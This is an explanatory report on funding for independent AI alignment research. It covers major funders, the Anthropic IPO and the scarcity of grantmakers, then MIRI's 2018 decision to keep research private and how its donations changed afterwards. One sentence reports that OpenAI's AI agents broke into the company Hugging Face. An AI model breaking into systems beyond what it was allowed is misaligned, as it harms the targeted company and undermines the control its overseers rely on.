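# Funding independent AI alignment research, and how donors judge work they cannot read

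## Who pays for independent alignment research, and why some of it stays unpublished

Independent alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, carried out by nonprofits, small groups and individuals rather than by AI companies. It addresses the danger of misalignment, which Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes as AI systems pursuing goals that nobody gave them and harming people in the process. The work includes mathematics, such as theories of how a goal-directed system would behave if its designers tried to switch it off, and experiments on existing language models.

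Very little independent alignment research produces anything to sell, so the people who do it live mostly on gifts and grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations in the field, dates from 2000 and turned to the risks of AI in 2005. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes a sector that began with a small group of private donors and grew as AI itself drew attention.

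Those donors often cannot read the research they fund. Unpublished work is any research that is not publicly available, whatever the reason. Private research is unpublished work that its authors have chosen to withhold, as MIRI has done by default since 2018.

### What the work costs

Most of the cost is people, and grant sizes give a rough idea of it. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, is offering up to three fellows $160,000 for 2027, with alignment among its priority subjects, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A fellowship pays for a person's time rather than a specified project. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main funder of individual researchers, typically gave between $10,000 and $150,000.

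A small organisation can start on about the same amount. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that the research group Timaeus began in August 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors, people who decide where to grant a donor's money. By contrast, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, has a grant of more than $70 million over two years.

Experimenters depend heavily on compute, the processor time needed to train and run models, but researchers proving theorems hardly need it. The chipmaker Nvidia promised compute to British researchers working on AI safety and security. It valued this compute at $250 million over five years, more than any small group could buy.

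### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the dominant funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund, which runs a public donation platform, compiled these figures on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | no |
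| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | no |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | no |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | no |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100m | no |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | no |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | no |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | yes |
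| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | about $10m | yes |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (before August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | yes |

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave 72%. The total expected for 2026 is more than three times as large, about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share falls to 54%. These totals are rough because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and because Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is its allocation to catastrophic risks in general.

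Most of this funding may not go to alignment research, since the totals include policy work, security and training programmes. Coefficient's own count for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 was $351 million, and even that mixes research with courses and events. A finer breakdown is hard to find. Trace, Manifund's database of individual grants, relies on AI for most of its sorting by cause, and its totals for funders that report nothing are guesses.

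Donors fund independent alignment research in several ways. Longview advises rich donors and directs their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz joined in 2026. Lightcone Commons is a newer platform on which a panel of evaluators (people who assess applications for a funder) advises several donors at once. Some donors set up their own funds. The German investor Jan Beckers did so in September 2026, with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. People with less to give can donate to a pooled fund or directly to a project on Manifund.

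Governments play a smaller part. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the federal agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million. The AI companies' joint fund, which their industry body set up in 2023 with "$10 million+", appears to be winding down. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may become far more important, but by 1 November it had not published a list of grants from its AI resilience programme, which covers safety.

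### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values at $112 billion at the offer price.

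UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays an estimate of that total by the news site TechCrunch: about $80 billion in a Public Benefit Fund that holds 5% of Anthropic's shares, $23 billion in staff pledges, and $53 billion in shares that the company will add to match those pledges. For comparison, American charitable donations totaled $617 billion in 2025, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

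Nobody knows how much of this money will reach alignment research. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that likely recipients include AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. But the Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study the effect of AI on workers, and charities for the global poor and for animals are seeking donations from the same staff. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the gifts may then sit in donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants later.

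Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $81.91, below the offer price, on 24 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. The founders' pledge corresponds to about 1.35 billion shares, so its value fell from roughly $131 billion to $111 billion in three trading days. That paper loss is more than thirty times what all the funders in the table gave in 2025.

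In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) worried in September that independent scrutiny of the AI companies is becoming dependent on their valuations. Her example was Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Redwood relies on Coefficient's money. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and OpenAI has not yet done so.

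The worry is reasonable, but late or missing gifts are probably a bigger problem than a low share price, especially for organisations that hire this winter expecting the money. Even if the shares fell 90% from the offer price, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $11 billion, many times what the field now spends. A fall caused by stalled AI progress would be tolerable because the research would also become less urgent, but if a serious accident caused it, donors would lose their money just when they most needed to spend it.

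Independence is a separate concern, because people who owe their wealth to AI companies would be paying for research that may embarrass those companies. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it would donate its stakes in the AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation. This addresses Coefficient's own conflict of interest, but doesn't help a grantee whose other donors hold Anthropic stock.

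Effective altruism has already lost one major backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, who received a 25-year sentence for cryptocurrency fraud. The head of one animal welfare charity told Pollard that the movement had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But AI safety still did in 2025, when 72% of the listed money came from one source.

### Why more money can miss small researchers

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. During his two and a half years at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. He spent twenty minutes on the estimate and was writing to recruit grantmakers, but if it is roughly right, a billion dollars a year comes to between $17 million and $33 million for each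 evaluator.

Suppose a $30,000 proposal from a stranger takes a tenth as long to evaluate as a $10 million renewal. Evaluating the renewal still directs more than thirty times as much money per hour, so the small grant is a poor use of the evaluator's time. The stranger's proposal can go unread even if nobody thinks badly of the stranger.

None of the five funders with the largest expected budgets in the table takes general applications, and together they account for almost 90% of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient runs open calls on set subjects, but the smallest award in Project Tailwind, its call for founders, is $200,000. Macroscopic accepts proposals by email but does not answer most of them. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post announcing a public database of projects seeking funding, describes many independent researchers and early-stage projects that fall below the big funders'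 thresholds or outside their networks.

Funding for small grants can shrink while total funding grows. In 2025 Longview more than doubled its giving, while the Long-Term Future Fund's recorded grants fell to $1.2 million, from $5–6 million a year through 2024. The number of grants fell to 20, from between 100 and 200 a year. The fund closed in August 2026, and its parent, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. EA Funds argued that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutional funders do not make grants of that size.

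Good projects may be scarce as well as money. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of evaluators had held the work back, but said that when his team looked for missed opportunities, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. The first round of grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications, which could reflect either limited capacity to evaluate and fund projects or a shortage of excellent ones. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, is closing some of the funding gap. It has made over 1,200 grants, almost all of them in 2026, averaging about $7,000. Grants of that size suit newcomers with short projects better than researchers who are years into difficult theoretical work.

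New donors may not help much if they copy the old ones. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich AI staff to find only a handful of established groups able to take their money. He is writing about political advocacy in Washington, but donors with no time to read alignment research would also have reason to choose a group they already know.

### Three reasons for not publishing

A researcher who has published nothing may not have finished the work yet. This is the easiest case for a donor to judge, because the donor can look at a plan, a draft or partial results, and can ask again in a year. But theoretical work has no predictable schedule. Two years without a paper may mean that the problem is hard or that the researcher is stuck, and the drafts may not show which.

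Other work stays unpublished because nobody has written it up, even though the researcher knows the answer. It is recorded only in notebooks, chat logs and the memories of a few colleagues. A clear paper can take months to write, and a researcher who isn't building an academic career may see little reward for the effort. Donors can then judge the work only by spending an hour with the researcher or asking people who have worked with them. This favours researchers who live near donors and talk well.

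Researchers also withhold some work as an infohazard, meaning information that could do harm if it spread. In alignment, this is mostly ideas that might speed up AI capabilities. A donor can look at what the same researchers published earlier or, if they agree, ask a trusted evaluator to read the work in confidence. Otherwise the donor has to rely on the researchers' reputation. An outsider can't distinguish a result too dangerous to publish from no result, and a donor who accepts this explanation from an honest group has no obvious way to reject it from a dishonest or deluded one.

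One reason for leaving work unpublished can also lead to another. A group that expects to keep its results internal has less incentive to write them up properly, so after a few years even a donor it trusts may find little to read.

Funders have different rules about publication. Manifund makes everything on its platform public. The Foresight Institute's 2026 call for AI projects required grantees to open-source all funded work, so they could not withhold it, though they could still be slow to release it. EA Funds leaves a grant out of its public database when it agrees with the grantee that the work needs privacy, and counts it only in aggregate reports. Other donors then cannot tell that anyone has reviewed and approved the work. Evaluators' records are incomplete for the same reason. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe.

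### Why published theory is hard to judge too

Donors would find this research hard to judge even if all of it were published. A charity that hands out cash can run a trial and count what happened to the recipients, and a company that trains models can report a test score. A paper on how a system far more capable than today's should reason about its own goals has no product or score to evaluate. A competent mathematician can check whether its theorem follows from its assumptions, but that does not establish whether the assumptions describe any AI system that someone will build. Campos and Schiff note that some of the field's concerns may bear out only in the future, which limits feedback on what works.

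Judgements of the early theory can differ widely. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that only a minority of people at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts might not apply to concrete systems. They also report that researchers still use many of the concepts the two groups emphasised, including "corrigibility", roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it. A donor in 2010 could have read all the published work and still not known whether this criticism or the lasting use of the concepts would matter more.

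Few people can give that donor a useful opinion. They need to understand the mathematics, have a view on where AI is going, and have some independence from the authors. The field is so small that the best-qualified readers are often the authors' friends or rivals. Full-time evaluators only partly solve this, because the job, as Hazell describes it, rewards breadth and involves a fair amount of deferring to others.

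Evaluators also learn slowly from experience. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. Timaeus was one such success. It later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. But Manifund chose this example while raising money for more regranting. An evaluator with ten failures in a row may have poor judgement or ordinary luck, and it could take a decade of grants to tell which.

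## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: private research from 2018 and its effect on donations

MIRI's theoretical work was hard to judge even when it was public. On 22 November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. It had reported its fundraising in detail for years and continued to do so, which makes it one of the few organisations whose records might show an effect of secrecy on donations.

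### What MIRI stopped publishing

*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Several MIRI staff wrote the announcement, and Nate Soares, then the executive director, signed it. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), staff had been withholding more and more results since early 2017, so people who gave in December 2017 were already paying for some work they would not see.

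Until 2017 MIRI mostly did mathematical research, which it called Agent Foundations. Its researchers studied how a reasoner should think when it is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. One published result, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. This work continued after 2018, some of it in public.

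The new programme involved much more coding. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. Gradient descent can produce a capable system that nobody understands, so MIRI wanted an equally broadly applicable method whose products people could understand and direct from the start. Its researchers also ran experiments on alignment problems that they considered deeper than any that others had implemented in code.

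Soares called the goal of this work "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten he was confused about infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he wasn't, because he had learned better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. Such progress is hard to demonstrate, and Soares conceded that, for the moment, people would have to recognise it mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

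### Why MIRI chose privacy

The first reason was speed. MIRI's staff thought AI might cause a catastrophe before anyone understood how to align it, and explaining early ideas to outsiders leaves less time for new ones. Soares had solved the original version of a problem about how an AI system could trust the successors it builds, and wrote that the paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." MIRI's review of 2018, published in 2019, still listed the paper as forthcoming.

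Soares also expected privacy to help researchers concentrate. He wrote that people don't notice how much effort they spend imagining an audience until they have worked in private for a while, and he compared MIRI to start-up companies that find it useful to work in secret. He did not consider this a major reason for privacy on its own.

Soares put more weight on freedom of thought. MIRI's researchers knew that an alignment idea might help people build more capable AI, and some reported flinching away from ideas they hadn't yet checked for this danger. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its safety only if someone wanted to publish it. The evidence for this benefit consists of the impressions of the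 researchers, including Soares, and doesn't show whether they got more done.

The possibility that MIRI's ideas could advance AI capabilities was itself a reason for secrecy. Soares explained this by comparing alignment insights to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which computes with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, guarantees that errors stay within known limits but doesn't make any computation faster. If alignment insights are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Knowing probability theory doesn't let anyone sort pictures of cats, but the theory was central to how people discovered machine learning. Publishing insights of this kind could speed up the technology that MIRI feared. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which kind a given insight was, so he favoured waiting to publish, possibly for a very long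 time.

This argument is weaker if powerful AI is close, because others would then have little time to turn MIRI's theory into capabilities. Soares accepted this, but his colleagues disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if there was little.

Finally, Soares thought outsiders would lose little by not seeing the research. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares considered MIRI's work to be still at the stage of the notes. Machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

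Of the last two reasons, one treats the ideas as potentially powerful and the other treats them as useless to outsiders. Both can hold if the ideas are useless to outsiders now but may become powerful later, and an idea is hard to take back once it is public.

Most of MIRI's reasons for keeping research private would also apply to harmless work. A researcher in a hurry has as much reason to skip writing up a safe result as a dangerous one. Donors who imagined a large store of dangerous discoveries probably overestimated how much of the research was withheld because it was dangerous.

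### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with them.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less useful criticism from visitors and from scientists at other institutions.
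- MIRI would find it harder to raise money, because prospective donors would have less of its work from which to judge whether it deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would itself cost time and strain relationships.

He expected these costs to be substantial. MIRI would try to offset the damage to recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. He wrote that the remaining costs, including the harm to fundraising, "will probably be paid in full".

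These costs had kept MIRI from going private years earlier. One thing that changed was money, which Soares now described as less of a bottleneck than before. An organisation with three months of salaries in the bank could hardly have made the same decision. The donations MIRI received in 2017, its largest ever, therefore helped make the secrecy possible. They also mean that any comparison of fundraising before and after the policy starts from an unusually good year.

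Early readers worried more about the field than about MIRI's finances. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Ben Pace called the policy sensible for people who need to concentrate, but very bad for outreach and field-building. A doctoral student writing about related problems feared that his dissertation would duplicate results MIRI already had. Another reader pointed out that a bright young person who might join MIRI in five years would be learning the subject from what MIRI published online.

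### What donors could still see

MIRI used to give its donors a crude scorecard. At the start of the year, Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations work, predicted how much progress each line of research would make, using a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Afterwards, MIRI published his predictions next to the results. For 2017, he predicted a 3 for decision theory and scored it 3, but he predicted a 1 for research on delegating safely to another agent and scored it 4.

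Of the five categories scored for 2018, three fell short of the predictions and two matched them. MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress, because more of the year's work had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. It then declined to make predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell what it would release. The scorecard was never strong evidence, since staff marked their own work, but it let donors check forecasts against outcomes until the policy ended it.

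Donors then had to rely more on general reports. In MIRI's 2019 appeal, Soares described progress on the new research as slower than expected but steady, and said he felt less confused each week. As an example of the kind of thing that encouraged his team, he mentioned realising that order theory, a branch of mathematics about rankings, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results already and expected some "reasonably soon". Donors could use this candid account for little more than deciding whether to trust him.

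### Four fundraisers

MIRI ran public fundraisers at the end of 2017, 2018 and 2019, then none until 2025. The figures come from MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), its closing tally for 2018, *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* and *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

| Fundraiser | Targets | Raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25M | $2,504,625 | 358 |
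| 2018 | $500,000 and $1.2M | $946,981 | 345 |
| 2019 | $1M | $601,120 | over 259 |
| 2025 | $6M, with a stretch target of $10M | $3,402,437, of which $1.6M was a matching grant | about 350 |

The 2018 figures rose slightly as late gifts came in. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) gives $951,817 from 348 donors, and the calculations below use that count.

MIRI set its fundraising targets differently in 2017 and 2018. In 2017 it based them on how fast it could grow while keeping a year and a half of reserves. In 2018 it wanted the year's income to cover the next year's ordinary budget, which it put at $4.8 million in its 2018 appeal. It had raised about $4.3 million by 25 November, so the first target was the remaining $500,000. The second target, $1.2 million, would have let income keep up with faster growth, as MIRI explained when the fundraiser opened.

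### Did secrecy cost MIRI money?

The 2018 fundraiser opened four days after the announcement and raised 62% less than the 2017 one. A fall in cryptocurrency donations explains the drop. The 2017 fundraiser came at the height of a boom in cryptocurrency prices, and 66% of the money arrived in that form, including $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the Ethereum network. A year later, prices had fallen and cryptocurrency made up about 6% of donations. Cryptocurrency donations fell from about $1.65 million to less than $60,000, which is more than the whole fall in the total. Other donations rose slightly, from about $850,000 to $895,000.

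This comparison makes 2018 look somewhat better than it was. Professional poker players matched donations to MIRI in both years, but they paid in bitcoin the first year and mostly in ordinary money the second. Excluding their contributions, non-cryptocurrency donations fell by about a fifth, to roughly $665,000. Secrecy could explain some of that fall, but so could the poker match, which may have changed how or when some donors gave.

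MIRI's small supporters didn't leave at once. In the week ending 27 November 2018, MIRI took part in a matching campaign that rewarded charities for the number of their donors as well as the amount those donors gave. MIRI received 64 qualifying donations, compared with 22 for the runner-up, and 91% of the matching money.

According to MIRI, the number of contributors fell from 745 in 2017 to 637 in 2018, with 27% fewer new donors but more returning ones. It seems more likely that the boom of 2017 had brought in people with sudden wealth, and that there were fewer such people a year later, than that secrecy caused most of the fall. The policy was public for less than six weeks of 2018. It may still have put off some newcomers, who might be less willing to trust MIRI without papers than people who already knew it.

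The 2019 fundraiser is a better test, because donors had known about the policy for a full year. It raised 37% less than in 2018 and missed its target by about $400,000. MIRI listed eight possible causes and said it did not know their relative strength. The first on the list was cryptocurrency prices, and some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for a better price before giving again. The second was secrecy. Several donors had said they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities, and an analyst writing as Larks had raised the same problems in an annual review of alignment charities.

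The other six were a change in American tax law, fewer matching schemes, MIRI's growing budget, the chance absence of very large gifts (no single gift exceeded $100,000), donors leaving well-paid jobs to work on the problem themselves, and MIRI's own earlier advice to give sooner rather than later.

Donors' statements to MIRI are the only direct evidence that secrecy cost it money. They are reasonably good evidence that it lost some donations, but donors who had lost interest for other reasons could have cited secrecy as a polite excuse. MIRI also did not report how much the donors who cited secrecy would otherwise have given.

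Matching schemes account for much of the fall from 2018. That year they supplied about $350,000, including $229,000 from the poker players' drive. MIRI did not take part in that drive in 2019. Without matching money, donors gave about $600,000 in 2018 and at most $555,000 in 2019. The 2019 figure excludes Facebook's match but still includes employers' matches, which MIRI did not total. Donors' own gifts therefore fell by about 7%, or slightly more. The fall in the number of donors is less reliable, because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person and had many more of them in 2019.

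Gifts might have grown without the policy. A reasonable guess is that secrecy cost MIRI between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand dollars that December, compared with a planned budget of $6.8 million for 2020. This guess includes the effect of disappointment as well as secrecy, because the same appeal told donors that research was going slowly. Someone who gave less after reading it may have wanted results, and a paper explaining the lack of them would not have satisfied that donor.

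MIRI could absorb a loss of this size because foundations were paying for most of its work. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. The two funders supplied more than four-fifths of the year's reported support. Soares had expected MIRI to bear the full loss of donations from keeping its research private, but MIRI no longer relied most on the donors who were most likely to give less for that reason.

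### What became of the private research

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, Soares wrote that, of the research MIRI had started in 2017, the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong.

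Part of the trouble was that the research was moving too slowly. MIRI believed it was working against a deadline, so it saw no point in continuing research that would succeed too late. MIRI had justified its privacy policy largely by speed, and the slow progress casts some doubt on that reasoning. It doesn't prove that privacy slowed the work, since the same researchers might have done no better in public. But outsiders could not try to repair the approach while MIRI was pursuing it, and Soares had listed the loss of such help among the policy's drawbacks.

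Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the project, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI also reported public work from the year, including new mathematical models of agents by Garrabrant and of reasoning under uncertainty by Vanessa Kosoy. It warned, however, that its public work was not representative of the rest. It decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter, partly because it already had strong support and partly because it wanted to have firmer plans to offer donors first.

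MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure, since few outsiders could have objected if it had said nothing. But the announcement described the failed approach only in general terms. Another group with a similar idea in 2021 would have learned that MIRI had tried something like it, but little about where it failed.

### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

Less than five months later, MIRI received its largest donation ever. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous investor gave 3,001 units of the cryptocurrency MKR, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The day before the announcement, Buterin had given 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. The two gifts totaled almost $20 million, about 33 times what the 2019 fundraiser raised.

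Both donors had given to MIRI before. The anonymous investor had donated $1.01 million in ether in 2017, and Buterin had supported that year's fundraiser. MIRI did not publish the donors' reasons. They may have formed their opinion of MIRI when more of its work was public, in which case MIRI was benefiting from a reputation that a new private group would not have. They may also have known the people involved and cared little about papers.

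Buterin made his gift the same week he began selling large quantities of joke currencies and giving away the proceeds. According to *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, the creators of several such currencies had sent him the coins as a publicity stunt, assuming he would never sell them. At their peak the coins were worth about $13 billion. In the same few days he also gave the charity evaluator GiveWell 13,292 ether, more than twelve times MIRI's amount.

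The anonymous investor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI therefore had several years of partial funding whatever its research produced, whereas a donor who gives one year at a time can stop after a bad year.

MIRI's revenue in 2021 was $25.6 million and its expenses were $6.8 million, according to tax-return figures compiled in Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. MIRI therefore took in more than three and a half times what it spent that year, just after admitting that its main private project had failed. These gifts are weak evidence of whether publishing would have brought in more small donations, but they make it hard to argue that secrecy was the main influence on MIRI's income. High cryptocurrency prices and two people who already liked MIRI mattered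 far more.

### From research to a public campaign

MIRI lived on its reserves for the next few years. It planned a fundraiser for 2024 but did not hold it, and in its 2024 end-of-year update it reported just over two years of reserves. Its tax return for that year, summarised in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, showed revenue of $1.53 million and expenses of $6.51 million. MIRI held no formal public fundraiser between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, so there are no fundraising results from the years after the research failed to compare with earlier ones.

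MIRI concentrated on technical research until about 2022. It then turned to warning the public and governments about the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to working out how countries could stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a New York Times bestseller in 2025. A separate team wrote about governance and drafted an international agreement. MIRI continued to support only a small amount of in-house alignment research.

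MIRI opened a new fundraiser in December 2025. It projected $10 million in reserves at the end of the year and a budget of $8 million for 2026. It wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it was $6 million short. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match other donations dollar for dollar, up to $1.6 million. MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of its past funders would support the new work.

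About 350 donors gave $1,802,437 and secured the full match. Only $514,853 of this arrived before 25 December, and $582,427 came in on the last day of the year. The 155 returning donors supplied 62% of the money, and 195 new donors supplied the rest.

MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever, which is true if the matching grant is counted. Without matching money, donors gave less than in 2017, when they gave about $2.2 million on top of the poker players' match. The number of donors was about the same in both years. MIRI also noted that cryptocurrency markets were down, which may have reduced gifts from some of its traditional supporters.

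Much larger gifts followed early in 2026. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January to complete the $6 million target, and Moskovitz then gave $10 million. These gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Of the $16.3 million total, 61% came from Moskovitz and 11% from the 350 public donors.

By 2025, MIRI had still not published the research it was keeping private in 2019, but it had mostly stopped doing research of that kind and was asking for money for different work. Its projected budget for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for "research", which by then was largely governance work. A donor who thought alignment theory was hopeless, and that governments should halt AI development, had little reason to fund MIRI in 2019 and a strong reason to do so in 2025. The change in donations therefore doesn't show that donors punished MIRI for secrecy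 and later rewarded it for openness.

AI had also become far more prominent, and other funders of AI safety were giving more. Moskovitz's gift makes up most of the money, and MIRI gave no reasons for it in its announcement. At most, the 2025 results fit the idea that donors like work they can inspect. Anyone could read the book or watch interviews with its authors, and form an opinion without a mathematician's help. Even so, the appeal was well short of its target until two wealthy people stepped in.

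### The argument over a list of outputs

MIRI's old secrecy came up again during its 2025 fundraiser, when a reader commenting on its Effective Altruism Forum appeal asked for a concrete list of its outputs and budget over the last several years. The reader understood that MIRI had withheld most of its work because of infohazards, and wrote that this might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money but seemed a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public.

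As a compromise, the reader proposed that MIRI describe the projects that were safe to describe and give their costs. For the dangerous ones, it could disclose the staff hours spent, the general type of project, whether the project was still active, and any later effects it could point to.

A MIRI employee replied that people were overestimating the role of infohazards. They were part of the reason for MIRI's policy of closed research, but MIRI had a different reason for not publishing complete lists of outputs and spending. It wanted the freedom to try many odd projects, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one.

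The employee then distinguished two kinds of donors. Some are content to fund a series of experiments by people they trust, knowing that most will fail and a few may succeed spectacularly. Others want to buy a specific, known product. MIRI was appealing to the first kind, and the employee wrote that the second "should rightly send fewer of their dollars to MIRI", while granting that most readers of the forum probably belonged to the second.

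This is an honest warning, and it probably saved some donors from disappointment. Demanding a justification for everything is also dangerous, because staff may start to choose projects that look good on a list. But the reply doesn't quite answer the reader, who had not asked MIRI to promise a product. A donor who is willing to see nine projects in ten fail still wants to know whether any have succeeded and how much the failures cost.

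A follow-up comment made much the same point, with questions about which projects had been great successes and how MIRI knew, which failures had been reasonable bets at the time, and what the record implied about the team's ability to carry out future projects. It also listed several charities that often change direction and still have to answer such questions when fundraising.

The employee, answering personally and not for MIRI, called the Agent Foundations work and the book clear successes. The employee said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing", and that smaller and clearer projects had worked out more often than large or vague ones. The employee also thought that MIRI was well calibrated, meaning that projects succeeded about as often as its staff predicted. Outsiders could not check this without the forecasts, and Garrabrant's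 public forecasts had stopped after 2018.

In its 2020 update, MIRI had already disclosed much of what the reader wanted to know about its largest private project, including its general type, its status and its lack of success, but not its cost. MIRI spent about $3.75 million in 2018, around $6 million in 2019 and a little over $7.4 million in 2020, or roughly $17 million in total. The failed research must have cost less than that over those three years, since the total also includes public research, recruitment workshops and a new office, but a donor can't tell whether it cost $4 million or $12 million.

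Revealing that number for a finished project would probably not help anyone build dangerous AI. The proposal is harder to apply to ongoing projects. If a respected group announced that it had moved half its staff to one type of work, competitors might guess that the work was promising. Donors would also have to take the hours and the status on trust, unless MIRI let an outsider inspect its records.

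The employee could not offer a comparison to help outsiders predict future projects, because MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before. The closest substitute was the book, which had also been a new kind of project. The book's reception is decent evidence that MIRI can run a publicity campaign, but it barely helps in judging how well MIRI chose its private research.

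## An outside analyst without access: Larks's annual comparison of alignment charities

Every year from 2016 to 2021, a writer using the pseudonym Larks read the year's research on AI safety, compared what each organisation had produced with what it had spent, and told donors where he planned to give. He worked in finance and wrote the reviews in his spare time. He had no access to private research, so when MIRI decided to keep its results internal, he lost most of the evidence he had used to judge it.

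### How the reviews worked

In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks compared his role to GiveWell's in global health, or to that of a securities analyst who studies companies for investors. He based his opinion of each organisation on public papers, budgets and answers to a few emailed questions, and he showed many organisations a draft of their section before publishing it.

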